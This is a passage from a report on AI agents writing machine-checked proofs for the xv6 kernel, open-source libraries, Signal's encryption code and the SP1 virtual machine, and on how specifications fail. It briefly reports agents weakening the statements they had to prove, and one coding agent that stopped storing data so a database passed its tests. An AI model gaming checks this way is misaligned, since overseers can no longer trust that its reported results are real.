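Testing might have found the overflow, but some of the other bugs would have been very hard to find that way. xv6's developers tested it only in the emulator QEMU, which did not reproduce stale instructions in the cache and starts with the page-table feature switched on, contrary to the RISC-V standard. The serial port fault appeared late even in the proof. Agents had proved the two routines correct separately, and only the final theorem exposed the conflict, because both required ownership of the same device.

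`kill(0)` broke no invariant. The researchers found the problem when they wrote down what `kill` does and the description looked odd. This benefit of writing specifications has little to do with proofs.

A blocked proof revealed the fault in the RISC-V formal model. Some processors record in the page table whether a program has used a page. The model wrote this record without checking whether another core had just removed the entry, which could restore access to memory the kernel had already freed. The model's developers agreed that this was a real error. But a fault that made the model behave better than real hardware would not block any proof, so a kernel proved correct could still fail on a real computer.

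### Testing the formal model

To look for such faults, Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short tests in RISC-V assembly. They ran them in QEMU, on a VisionFive 2 circuit board and on a simulation of CVA6, another RISC-V processor. Each test stores its result in a 4,096-byte page of memory. Some tests produce more than one result because they make several cores race each other. For every page they observed, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to prove in Rocq that the formal model can produce the same page.

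The tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Many were irrelevant to xv6, but two showed that the formal model left out behavior that occurs in QEMU. The model's disk carried out requests in the order it received them, while QEMU's sometimes reordered them. The model's memory showed every core the same sequence of writes, but in QEMU a core could briefly miss another core's latest write. The researchers changed the formal model in both cases and had the proofs redone.

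The verification still has gaps. The RISC-V standard lets processors reorder memory accesses more freely than the formal model currently does, and the theorem does not cover processors that reorder them in ways the model excludes. The model also describes only one design for the cache of address translations, and QEMU behaves differently. The circuit board lacks some features that xv6 uses, so the theorem does not apply to xv6 on that board. The disk tests ran only in QEMU, and nobody has compared the disk's formal model with a physical disk.

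### Cost, and how it compares with seL4

The project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers. The agents ran for 2,153 hours and produced 235 million tokens (pieces of text). About 9% of the session records are missing, so the true figures are somewhat higher. The cost excludes the researchers' salaries, which would surely be the largest expense.

Two people working every day for 102 days would be about 0.6 person-years of work, roughly a twentieth of the 11 person-years specific to seL4's proof.

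That ratio is a rough guide, because the theorems differ. The xv6 proof covers several cores, direct memory access and boot code, which seL4's does not. But seL4 has a proof of confidentiality and is fit for real products, while xv6 is a teaching system whose formal model doesn't include a network device. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could also build on Iris and the Sail formal model, which took other people years to develop. Kaashoek is one of xv6's creators, and both men have published on verified file systems since at least 2015, so a utility's engineers would probably need much longer with the same agents.

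Lines of proof are an even worse measure. Agents wrote about 1.27 million of the 1.6 million lines, or 190 for each line of xv6, compared with about 19 for each line of seL4 in 2009. After the project, an agent translated everything to Lean with much less supervision, and the new version was half as long.

The maintenance figures may matter more for infrastructure. Even a small change to xv6 moves addresses throughout the compiled kernel and breaks many proofs. Agents repaired them after each of 26 updates. For the 25 updates with surviving records, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours because the C code had gained a new check and the specification also had to change.

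## Crash-freedom proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent 102 days on a single kernel. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem published a study of 123 open-source libraries, none of them designed for verification. They had Claude prove one narrow property of code in each library, namely that no input below a certain size makes that code crash.

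The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software. Many read external data, as the substation parser does. One is libexpat, which reads XML, and the substation standard IEC 61850 uses XML for configuration files. A fault in a library like this affects every product that contains it, and operators often don't know which products do.

### How a fuzzing harness becomes a specification

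Somebody normally has to work out what a program is for before anyone can specify it. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of that work by using the harnesses that the libraries already had. A harness is a small program that feeds inputs to one entry point of a library, meaning a function that other programs call. For the substation parser, it might look like this:

```
read the input
if the input is longer than 259 bytes: exit normally
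copy the input into the 259-byte receive buffer
parse the message in the receive buffer
exit normally
```

A fuzzer runs the harness millions of times with different inputs and reports any input that makes it fail. The study replaced these runs with a theorem about the compiled harness and library:

for every input smaller than 64 MiB, the program exits normally, with no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion.

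EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists these failures. An assertion is a check that programmers write into code to stop the program if a condition is false. Listing memory-safety errors separately is important because an overflow often doesn't stop a program. The faulty parser, for example, may keep running after it overwrites 188 bytes beyond its buffer.

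The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MiB has more than 160 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a negligible share of them. The theorem would be false for the faulty parser because of the lengths 252 to 255. It would be true for the repaired parser, but also for a parser that rejected every message.

The method scales easily because the postcondition is the same for every library. The harness supplies the precondition. The second line of the example excludes messages longer than 259 bytes, so the theorem is useful only if the code that receives messages from the network never passes on a longer one. Similarly, one harness for cJSON, a small library that reads the JSON data format, discards any input that doesn't end in a zero byte, because the function it tests expects text to end that way. A proof about this harness doesn't protect an application that calls the function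 with text that lacks the zero byte.

Code without harnesses needs another source of specifications. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that volunteers' handwritten specifications for Rust's standard library plateaued around October 2025, after covering only a small fraction of it. A team at Amazon Web Services then built Autoharness, which generates a harness for every eligible function and calls the function with inputs that can take any value. This covers far more code, but some functions rely on their callers to pass sensible values, so a harness that allows any value can report failures that no real program would cause.

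### Why a small parser needs 630,000 lines of proof

The study covered 239 entry points. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, an average of roughly 750,000 per entry point. One entry point of cJSON has 391 lines of C and a proof of about 630,000 lines. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 190 for xv6 and 19 for seL4 in 2009.

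Most of the difference comes from counting lines of C when the proof is about machine code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The xv6 agents wrote nearly 150 lines of proof per instruction for a much stronger theorem. At xv6's ratio of instructions to source code, 391 lines of C would compile to only about 500 instructions. If the cJSON program has close to 18,000 instructions, nearly all of them must come from other code, mainly the standard C library that the compiler's tools copy into the program. That library starts the program, allocates memory and converts numbers to text, and a crash in any of this code would make the theorem false.

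The proof also has to establish many facts that a programmer takes for granted. For each instruction that reads or writes memory, it must show that the address lies in memory the program is allowed to use. In a loop, the same instruction may run millions of times with different addresses, so the proof needs an invariant that holds on every iteration.

Take a loop that skips spaces at the start of a text:

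```
i = 0
while text[i] is a space: i = i + 1
```

Suppose the text has *n* bytes and the last one is zero. A suitable invariant is *i* ≤ *n* − 1, which means the loop reads only inside the text. It holds at the start, when *i* = 0. If it holds and the loop finds a space at position *i*, then *i* cannot be the last position, because the byte there is zero. So *i* is at most *n* − 2, and the invariant still holds after the loop adds 1 to *i*. This argument covers texts of every length, but it depends on the zero byte at the end. For machine code, the argument must also state which registers contain *i* and the address of the text, and guarantee that nothing else has changed the text.

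### Proving, finding a bug, patching and resuming

Claude could not complete a proof for a library that had a relevant bug, so the work went in a cycle:

1. Claude writes proofs for the program's functions until it reaches a statement it cannot prove.
2. It works out whether the proof needs a better argument or some input really does break the program.
3. If the program is at fault, Claude writes a patch, and the compiler produces new machine code.
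4. Claude repairs the proofs that the patch has disturbed and continues.

OpenNET reports that in this way Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including buffer overflows and logic errors. One of the overflows was a vulnerability in libexpat, now listed as CVE-2026-56132.

Another fault, in a decompressor, appeared only with an input of about 20 MB. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because those run faster, and random changes to small files will never produce such a case. Faults that depend on size typically involve a counter that wraps around, like the one-byte total in the substation parser. A 32-bit counter wraps at about 4.3 billion, which a decompressor can reach with a 20 MB file if each byte of input produces 215 bytes of output. Common compression formats allow several times more. Large inputs don't make the proof harder, because the invariant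 has to hold for large and small inputs alike.

Attempting a proof can uncover useful bugs even if nobody finishes it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification company Runtime Verification, discuss a smaller example in which an engineer at Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's software packages in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very effective way to find bugs, but point out that a checked proof covers only its own formal description and specification. A description written by a language model may differ from the real code. The library proofs are much less exposed to this problem because they start from the compiled program, though they still need an accurate formal model of the processor and operating system.

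### Getting the patches accepted

Where Claude had to fix a library, the theorem covers the patched version. Users benefit only if the maintainers accept the patch and the companies that use the library install the new release. Maintainers also have good reason to be careful, because a patch that made a parser reject a difficult but valid message would satisfy the theorem and might cut off part of a control system.

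Google's *From finding to fixing* acknowledges that AI submissions are overwhelming open-source maintainers. Many have received large numbers of AI-generated patches that took more effort to review than they were worth, and some projects now have policies on AI contributions. Google is adding its own patching agent, CodeMender, to OSS-Fuzz, with checks meant to stop its patches from breaking existing functions.

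A separate AI bug-fixing effort gives an idea of how many fixes maintainers merge. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 projects. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, about 23%, and fixes for another 213 were awaiting a decision. The other 1,357 had neither a merged nor an open fix. The programme is still under way, so the final share may be higher.

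Publishing a proof can also alert attackers to an unpatched fault, since the patch reveals where the fault was. Under the general procedure that Anthropic (2026) describes for vulnerabilities Claude finds, outside security firms help assess them, and maintainers get private notice and time to issue a fix before the details become public.

### Tokens, newer models and reuse

The proofs took little human effort compared with seL4, but producing 180 million lines of proof requires a great deal of computing. The xv6 agents produced about 185 tokens per line of proof. At that rate, the cJSON proof would take about 117 million tokens and the whole study about 33 billion. These estimates extrapolate from one project and could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because repeated proof text takes few tokens to produce and failed attempts use many.

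The cost should fall because newer models need fewer tokens for the same kind of proof and agents can reuse earlier proofs. Every program in the study contains parts of the same C library, musl, so a proof that musl's memory-copying routine is safe can be reused for many programs. The routine sits at a different address in each program, so its proof must either work for any address or be repaired each time.

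When a library's maintainers publish a new version, agents could also repair the old proof instead of starting again, as they did for xv6.

### The computer in the theorem and the computers in use

The study's theorems cover a program running on a RISC-V processor under Linux, in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and the C library built in. Leip notes that Anthropic itself says most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, a different C library. With dynamic linking, the operating system connects a program at startup to whatever version of the library is on the computer, so installing a different version can change the program's behaviour without changing the program's own file.

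Proving a program safe on RISC-V reveals a lot about its source code, but doesn't prove it safe on other processors. For example, C compilers normally give a plain character a value from 0 to 255 on RISC-V Linux, but from −128 to 127 on x86. Suppose a library uses a character to look up an entry in a table of 256. For the byte 200, the RISC-V program reads entry 200, but the x86 program reads entry −56, which lies before the start of the table. The same source code could therefore have a valid crash-freedom proof on RISC-V and still cause a memory fault on x86, which most servers use.

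The proofs assume a single thread, which is another serious restriction for infrastructure. Control software often handles several connections at once, and two threads using the same library can corrupt data that each would handle correctly alone. OpenNET also mentions abnormal hardware behaviour, which the formal model leaves out. An application may also call functions that none of the 239 harnesses reach, or call the ones they do reach in a different order.

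The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began work on the x86 gap at almost the same time, in mid-September 2026. On 30 October they published what Leip believes is the first machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program that uses glibc. The proof is in Lean and covers everything from the moment Linux loads the program until it exits. Even simple programs are difficult to verify this way, because glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before the program's main function as musl does on RISC-V. One routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in musl's RISC-V version, while the glibc version for the chosen processor has 316, including 45 jumps. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way, but it does not rule out a crash during start-up. It also assumes one particular processor,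 no interference from outside the process and that requests to the kernel for memory always succeed. The program is again single-threaded and statically linked. The result is much smaller than the 239 theorems, but it concerns the kind of machine that utilities use.

### A program that never crashes and lets in the wrong user

Suppose a substation keeps a list of who may open which circuit breaker. Alice may open breaker 7, and Bob may not:

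```
Alice, breaker 7, yes
Bob,   breaker 7, no
```

A program checks each request as follows:

```
for each entry in the list:
    if entry.breaker = requested breaker: return entry.answer
return no
```

The program never checks the user's name. When Bob asks to open breaker 7, it finds Alice's entry first and returns "yes". It reads only valid memory, fails no assertion and exits normally, so someone could prove it crash-free for every request. Bob, or anyone who has taken over Bob's account, could still open the breaker.

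Such faults are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes them as behaviour that conflicts with the software's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. A search like this may well find the missing comparison, but finding nothing doesn't prove the program is correct. Trail of Bits lists real examples of logic bugs, including one that made go-jose, a library that checks signed messages, accept certain forged signatures.

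A harness can express more than crash freedom if its author adds assertions. For the breaker program, the author could write the following after the check:

```
if the answer is yes:
    assert that the list contains (user, breaker, yes)
```

Bob's request now makes the assertion fail, which counts as a crash, so the same proof method rules out the fault. Some fuzzing harnesses for compression libraries already compress the input, decompress the result and assert that it equals the original. A proof about such a harness would guarantee that every file below the size limit is restored exactly. But a library that left every file unchanged would also pass, as would one whose compressed files no other program could read. Ruling out those cases requires a more detailed specification.

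### From crash freedom to correct results

Anthropic and Theorem tried two richer specifications. For one, Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard that defines the zlib file format. The standard requires, for example, that the first two bytes, read as one number, be divisible by 31. A common pair is 120 and 156, which gives 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876, or 31 × 996.

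The format ends with a checksum made of two running totals. *A* starts at 1 and adds each byte of the uncompressed data. *B* starts at 0 and adds the new value of *A* after each byte. Both keep only the remainder after division by 65,521, and the checksum is

65,536 × *B* + *A*.

Code that started *A* at 0 would never crash, but it would reject every valid file from other software. A proof of crash freedom would therefore miss this mistake, while a proof of conformity to the standard would rule it out. Another advantage of a published standard is that its authors wrote it independently of the code and the AI system, though someone still has to translate its English into Rocq correctly.

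In the other experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the usual Python interpreter, behaves. CPython is a large C program with no official formal description, so the team also needed evidence that this description was right. They ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the differences, in about 850 programs, were known edge cases. Unlike the library proofs, this proof covers source code, so users also have to trust the Rust compiler.

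The researchers then planted seven bugs in the interpreter to compare testing with proof. Random testing missed five of them, and the proof missed none. This is not surprising for testing. If one random program in a million triggers a bug, the chance that 1.7 million random programs all miss it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,700,000 ≈ 18%.

For a bug that one program in ten million triggers, the chance rises to 84%.

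The proof's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sound proof cannot succeed for a program that violates its specification. The experiment mainly tested whether the specification was detailed enough to exclude these seven bugs, which is useful because a vague one would have allowed some of them. But the researchers put bugs only in the interpreter, not in the formal description. As with the RISC-V interpreter's specifications, the proof could not have revealed a mistake in that description, and only the comparison with CPython could have done so.

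## Signal: proving the security of compiled encryption code

A messaging program that sent every message unencrypted might never crash, so proving that it doesn't crash would not show that it is secure. Encryption code needs a specification of what an attacker can learn or forge. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of such specifications for libsignal, the library that encrypts chats in the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced the result in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. AI agents wrote the proofs in Lean using a system called AlphaProof Code. The theorems are about compiled machine code.

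### A secure design and an insecure program

A protocol is a set of rules for what each side computes, sends and deletes. Signal's protocol gives every message its own key. In simplified form, each phone holds a secret chain key *c*ₙ, and for message number *n* it computes

message key: *m*ₙ = G(*c*ₙ)

next chain key: *c*ₙ₊₁ = F(*c*ₙ)

and then deletes *c*ₙ and *m*ₙ. F and G are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a thief copies the keys from a phone after message 4. The thief gets *c*₅ and can compute the keys for messages 5, 6 and so on. To read message 4, the thief would need *c*₄, and getting it from *c*₅ would mean reversing F.

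Now suppose a programmer, while debugging, made the program write *c*₀ to a log file and forgot to remove that line. Every message still arrives and decrypts correctly, so functional tests pass. But a thief who finds the log can apply F four times and G once to get the key for message 4, and can read every other message in the chain in the same way. A proof that the protocol is secure remains valid, because it is about a design that deletes *c*₀.

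Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) recounts that Cohn-Gordon and colleagues proved security properties of Signal's design in 2016. Their proofs did not cover the program. Small coding errors can undo a sound design, and Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* mentions arithmetic errors, missing bounds checks and incorrect state transitions.

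### The attacks that the theorems exclude

AlphaProof Code's agents proved ten theorems about two parts of Signal's protocol, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. The PQXDH handshake gives two phones their first shared secret. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as the phones exchange messages.

Suppose an engineer in a control room messages a technician at a substation in a one-to-one chat, and an attacker controls the network between them.

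| Property | Example of an attack it excludes |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The attacker records the encrypted messages and works out what they say. |
| Authentication | The attacker sends "open breaker 7", and the technician's phone accepts it as the engineer's message. |
| Forward secrecy | The attacker records Monday's messages, steals the phone's current keys on Friday and decrypts the recording. |
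| Post-compromise security | The attacker copies the phone's keys on Monday, loses access to the phone, and is still reading new messages on Friday. |
| Handshake secrecy against a future quantum computer | The attacker records a handshake today and uses a quantum computer to recover its secret years later. |

The chain of keys alone does not provide post-compromise security, since a thief who has *c*₅ can compute every later key. The phones therefore generate fresh random secrets as the conversation continues and mix them into the chain. A thief who no longer has access to either phone doesn't know the new secrets and cannot compute the keys that depend on them. Post-compromise security offers no protection while the thief still has access to a phone.

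The agents proved these properties in two ways. A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect. The attacker may intercept, copy, reorder and replay messages, but can decrypt one only with the right key. A computational proof is more realistic, because it allows the attacker to run any feasible computation and to succeed by luck. A typical computational theorem has the form

chance of breaking the protocol ≤ *n* × (chance of breaking the key exchange + chance of breaking the cipher + …),

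where *n* is the number of sessions. If there are a billion sessions and the chances in the bracket add up to one in 10³⁰, the attacker's chance is at most one in 10²¹. If somebody finds a practical attack on the cipher, the bound becomes useless, although the theorem is still true.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs establish confidentiality, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. The result about a future quantum computer is symbolic, so it relies on the more idealised view of cryptography.

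### From the protocol to the instructions

The researchers compiled version 0.105.4 of libsignal and a companion library called spqr with the standard Rust compiler for 64-bit Arm processors running Linux. They linked the libraries to a small command-line harness that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The theorems are about the resulting executable file.

The argument has two main proofs. The first shows that the machine instructions carry out the steps in a formal specification, and it relies on a formal model of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set. As with xv6, this proof starts from the compiled file, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The second shows that an attacker cannot break the security properties of the specified steps.

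The first link demands more than a proof of functional correctness such as seL4's, because the code must also keep secrets. Suppose a specification lets a program fill the unused end of a message with any bytes. A program that put the secret key there would meet the specification, but anyone on the network could read the key. A specification for encryption code must therefore restrict what each transmitted byte may depend on.

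Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their theorems as the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The words "unmodified" and "widely used" matter because researchers had already verified protocol implementations at machine-code level. For example, Nasrabadi (2025) presents CryptoBap, a framework that does this for Arm and RISC-V programs.

### Millions of lines that nobody has to read

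The verification took four weeks, and the paper has nine authors. If all nine worked on it full-time, the effort was about 0.7 person-years, close to the figure for xv6. This estimate may leave out the time spent building AlphaProof Code.

Published counts of the proof's length differ. The short summary that accompanies DeepMind's announcement gives over three million lines of Lean. The announcement itself, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), gives over six million, and the paper gives the most precise figure, about 6.5 million. The two larger figures are evidently the same count of all the proof code that the agents generated, rounded differently. The figure of three million also refers to machine-checked proof, not the specification, so it may be an earlier total or exclude part of the proof.

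Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that the analysed code is 560 KB. If that means compiled code, it contains at most about 140,000 instructions, since each AArch64 instruction takes four bytes. The proof would then have at least 46 lines per instruction, compared with about 33 in the example from the library study and nearly 150 for xv6.

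Researchers used several language models to translate Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every statement. Agents running Gemini Carbon, a Google model, then wrote the proofs. AlphaProof Code accepts a proof only if Lean's proof checker confirms it against the approved specification. It therefore rejects a proof if the agent has weakened the statement it had to prove, as agents did in the CertiRocq and xv6 projects.

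Accounts of the project often mention that people needed to review only about 1% of the code base. This 1% is the material that agents marked for a second human look when they audited the finished proof, not the specification. The trusted text (the security specifications and the formal model of AArch64) has about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proof. By coincidence, xv6's final statement and its formal model of RISC-V total about the same number of lines.

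One commenter on Schneier's blog asked who would read six million lines, when a paperback has about 10,000. By that measure, the proof would fill 650 paperbacks and the trusted text fewer than three. The proof checker checks the proof, but people who understand both cryptography and Arm processors still need to read the trusted text carefully, because a mistake there could make a theorem true but useless.

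### Two old bugs put back

To test the specifications, the researchers reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long before, each in a separate copy of the code. For each copy, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

This is much stronger than failing to prove the program secure, which could just mean that the agents gave up too early. In simplified form, the two statements are:

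- secure: *for every* strategy the attacker could follow, the attacker does not learn the secret;
- insecure: *there is* a strategy by which the attacker learns the secret.

To prove the second statement, it is enough to give one strategy and show that it works. For the imaginary program that logs *c*₀, the strategy would be to record message 4, steal the log, apply F four times and G once, and decrypt the message.

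A proof of insecurity is also evidence that the specification is not so weak that every program meets it. If a writer accidentally defined the attacker as someone who never sees any messages, the agents could prove libsignal secure, but they could prove the same of a program that encrypts nothing. A specification that holds for the current code and provably fails for the same code with an old bug must distinguish between at least those two programs. This check is worthwhile because people do write faulty specifications, as in the CLEVER benchmark, where writers confused "and" with "if … then".

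However, the check used only two bugs, which cannot test every part of ten theorems. Both bugs violated symbolic theorems, so they provide little evidence about the computational ones. The specification's writers may also have known about the bugs, since Signal had already fixed them. In a more demanding test, outsiders would plant many different faults after the specification was final.

The proofs revealed no new vulnerabilities in the parts of libsignal that they cover, compared with hundreds of bugs found in the open-source libraries and 11 in xv6. The most likely explanation is that specialists had already examined Signal's code very closely. Water utility software has rarely had such scrutiny, so a similar project there would probably find more vulnerabilities.

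### What the theorems leave out

The theorems cover the test program, not the Signal app. The researchers expect the results to carry over to the Android and iPhone apps if those run the protocol code unchanged, but each app has its own compiled file, and nobody has proved the theorems for those files. The proof also doesn't cover group chats, conversations across several devices, or leaks through timing or power use.

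So is key generation, and everything else depends on it. Between 2006 and 2008, a fault in Debian Linux's version of the OpenSSL library left only about 32,000 possible keys of each type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A theorem that assumes unpredictable keys would still hold for a program with the same fault, but it would not protect the program's users.

The proof also doesn't cover Signal's servers. When the engineer first writes to the technician, the engineer's phone requests the technician's public key from a server. Hess (2026) explains in *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats* that a compromised server could supply the attacker's key instead, and the phone would then encrypt the messages for the attacker. Symbolic Software (2026) analysed Signal's design with its tool Verifpal and found that every property it tested fails if an attacker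 can replace both parties' long-term keys. Users can protect themselves by comparing safety numbers in person. Signal now also has an automatic check, which three auditors monitor.

Servers also store some information that encryption does not hide. In response to a US grand jury subpoena issued in October 2026, Signal handed over one account's creation time and the date it last connected, according to the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026). Finally, the phones show messages in readable form, so an attacker with spyware on the technician's phone can read them without breaking the encryption.

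Signal staff gave Chaudhuri and colleagues feedback on their method. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said afterwards that the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees. His assessment seems reasonable, since the proof covers the core of the system and revealed no flaws.

Signal is also taking part in Signal Shot, a separate project with Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean. Signal Shot aims to verify the protocol and its Rust source code. A source-level proof would be easier to reuse for Android, iPhones and desktop computers, but users would have to trust each platform's compiler.

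### Verified cryptography before AlphaProof Code

Verified cryptography was in everyday use long before agents could write proofs. HACL* is a library of ciphers, hash functions and other cryptographic functions, written in the verification language F* and translated to C. Its developers proved that the code is memory-safe, that it computes what the published standards define, and that secret values never influence which instructions run or which memory addresses they access. Mozilla began shipping parts of it in Firefox in 2017. In May 2026 Apple published proofs for two post-quantum algorithms in a library that runs on 2.5 billion devices, as Reinhardt reports. But researchers have reported faults in other verified cryptographic libraries.

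HACL*'s theorems show that each building block computes the right function, while the Signal theorems assume sound building blocks and show that the protocol code combines them securely. Agents can now also write the first kind of proof in bulk. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written entirely by language models, has Lean proofs for all its algorithms on six processor families, including proofs that their running time does not depend on secrets. To prove an encrypted control link secure, a power company would need both kinds of proof for the same compiled program.

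## Writing the specification: the SP1 verification and its gaps

Buyers of verified software have to check whether the supplier's theorems match the supplier's description of them. The theorems for SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine made by Succinct Labs, only partly matched their description. SP1 Hypercube runs RISC-V programs and produces a short cryptographic certificate that each program ran correctly. Other people can check the certificate without rerunning the program, which is useful for blockchains such as Ethereum.

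On 9 October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify "the correctness of the entire core" of the machine, and listed 62 instructions. In May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation published a review of the work. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62.

### What Succinct and Nethermind proved

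SP1 records each instruction it executes as a row of numbers. The numbers must satisfy a set of equations, called constraints, or SP1 cannot produce a valid certificate. The theorem about addition is roughly:

if a row satisfies the constraints for addition and matches the machine's state before the instruction, then SP1's next state equals the next state in the official Sail formal model of RISC-V.

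So nobody can obtain a certificate for a wrong addition, but the theorem does not guarantee that a correct addition gets one. The theorem would hold even if no row could satisfy the constraints, just as CompCert's theorem would hold for a compiler that rejects every program.

The announcement disclosed several limits. Each theorem covers a single instruction, and the proofs assume that memory is consistent and that some lookup tables and the mechanism linking different parts of the machine are correct.

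RISC-V's official tests then exposed a fault in JALR, an instruction that jumps to a computed address. The processor must add two numbers and set the last bit of the sum to zero. SP1 left out the second step and required the sum to be divisible by 4. If the sum was 1,001, the correct target was 1,000, but SP1 could not certify the jump. In testing, the software that produces certificates crashed. The JALR theorem did not reveal the fault because it assumed that the sum was divisible by 4. Compilers rarely produce such sums, so the practical effect may be small, though Gunton notes that an attacker might use one to stop the service. Succinct fixed the fault in its next release.

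After that, Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks had an AI agent list the goal and assumptions of every theorem and judge whether they were reasonable. This turned up most of the remaining gaps.

| Instructions | Gap |
|---|---|
| SLTI (compares a number with a constant) | the theorem assumes that one value is both 0 and 1 |
| JALR | the theorem excludes some valid programs |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU (load two or four bytes) | the theorem describes loading one byte, and its proof is unfinished |
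| LB, LBU (load one byte) | right theorem, unfinished proof |
| LD, LUI, AUIPC | no theorem |

A copy-and-paste error gave the SLTI theorem assumptions that no row can meet, so the theorem would hold whatever SP1 did. After correcting the error, the reviewers could easily prove the intended theorem, so SP1 had handled the instruction properly.

Nethermind's contract covered only arithmetic and logic instructions, where 40 of 41 proofs were good. Succinct handled the other 21 instructions itself, and 11 of those proofs were good. Gunton credits the announcement for listing assumptions but judges that it contained significant misleading statements, partly to simplify for a general audience and partly because of errors in the proofs. Readers could easily take "correctness of the entire core" to mean that the whole machine works.

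Gunton recommends proving a few theorems about the whole system instead of many small ones. The xv6 project did this, and contradictory assumptions like SLTI's would have blocked its final theorem. He also wants suppliers to name the exact versions of the program and the standard that a proof covers. SP1's proof files did not identify the version of SP1 they described.

### How specifications fail

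A specification can be wrong in several ways:

- It omits a requirement. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, describe a generated specification for a routine that should return a shortest list from a collection. It fixes the length of the result but doesn't require the result to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], the routine may return [9].
- It states the wrong requirement, like SP1's theorems about loading bytes. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal description of the database etcd, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that etcd implements.
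- A useless program satisfies it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. Every element of the result must be in both lists, and none may appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list meets it.
- It assumes something false about the inputs or the environment, as SP1's JALR theorem did. *FaithformBench* (2026) has an extreme case. From 3ˣ = 5 it follows that 3ˣ⁺² = 45, but the researchers gave a language model a version ending in 51. The model's formal statement made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion became provable.

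Coding agents can exploit such gaps. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes how one agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed the tests.

### A controller for two circuit breakers

A pumping station can draw power from the grid through breaker A or from a standby generator through breaker B. Connecting the two supplies to each other can wreck the generator and electrify lines that repair crews believe are dead. The obvious specification is:

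*A and B are never both closed.*

A controller that does nothing meets this rule, because both breakers stay open and the pumps stay off. Requiring that a breaker "eventually" closes barely helps, since the controller could wait a year. The specification needs a deadline:

*If the grid has been dead and the generator ready for the last 10 seconds, B is closed. If the grid has been healthy for the last 60 seconds, A is closed.*

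Breakers also take time to move. Suppose a breaker needs up to 0.1 seconds to open but can close in 0.05. If the controller sends "open A" and "close B" together, both breakers may be closed for 0.05 seconds, although the controller never ordered that. The rule therefore has to be about the metal contacts, and a proof needs an assumption about how fast they move. With that assumption, an engineer could prove that waiting 0.2 seconds between the two commands is safe.

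But if A's contacts have welded together, the controller will wait 0.2 seconds and close B anyway. It needs to check A's actual position. Suppose each breaker has two sensors, one that is on when the breaker is open and one that is on when it is closed. A closed breaker should read (off, on). If at most one sensor is wrong, it may also read (on, on) or (off, off), but never (on, off), the reading for an open breaker. So the controller can wait for (on, off) from A before it closes B. It must also not have just sent A a command to close, because A would still read as open while it moves.

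If A is welded shut and the grid is dead, the deadline requires B to close but the safety rule forbids it, so no controller can meet both. The deadline therefore needs an exception for faulty equipment. The exception has to depend on the equipment's real condition rather than on whether the controller has reported a fault, because a controller could report a fault at start-up and then do nothing.

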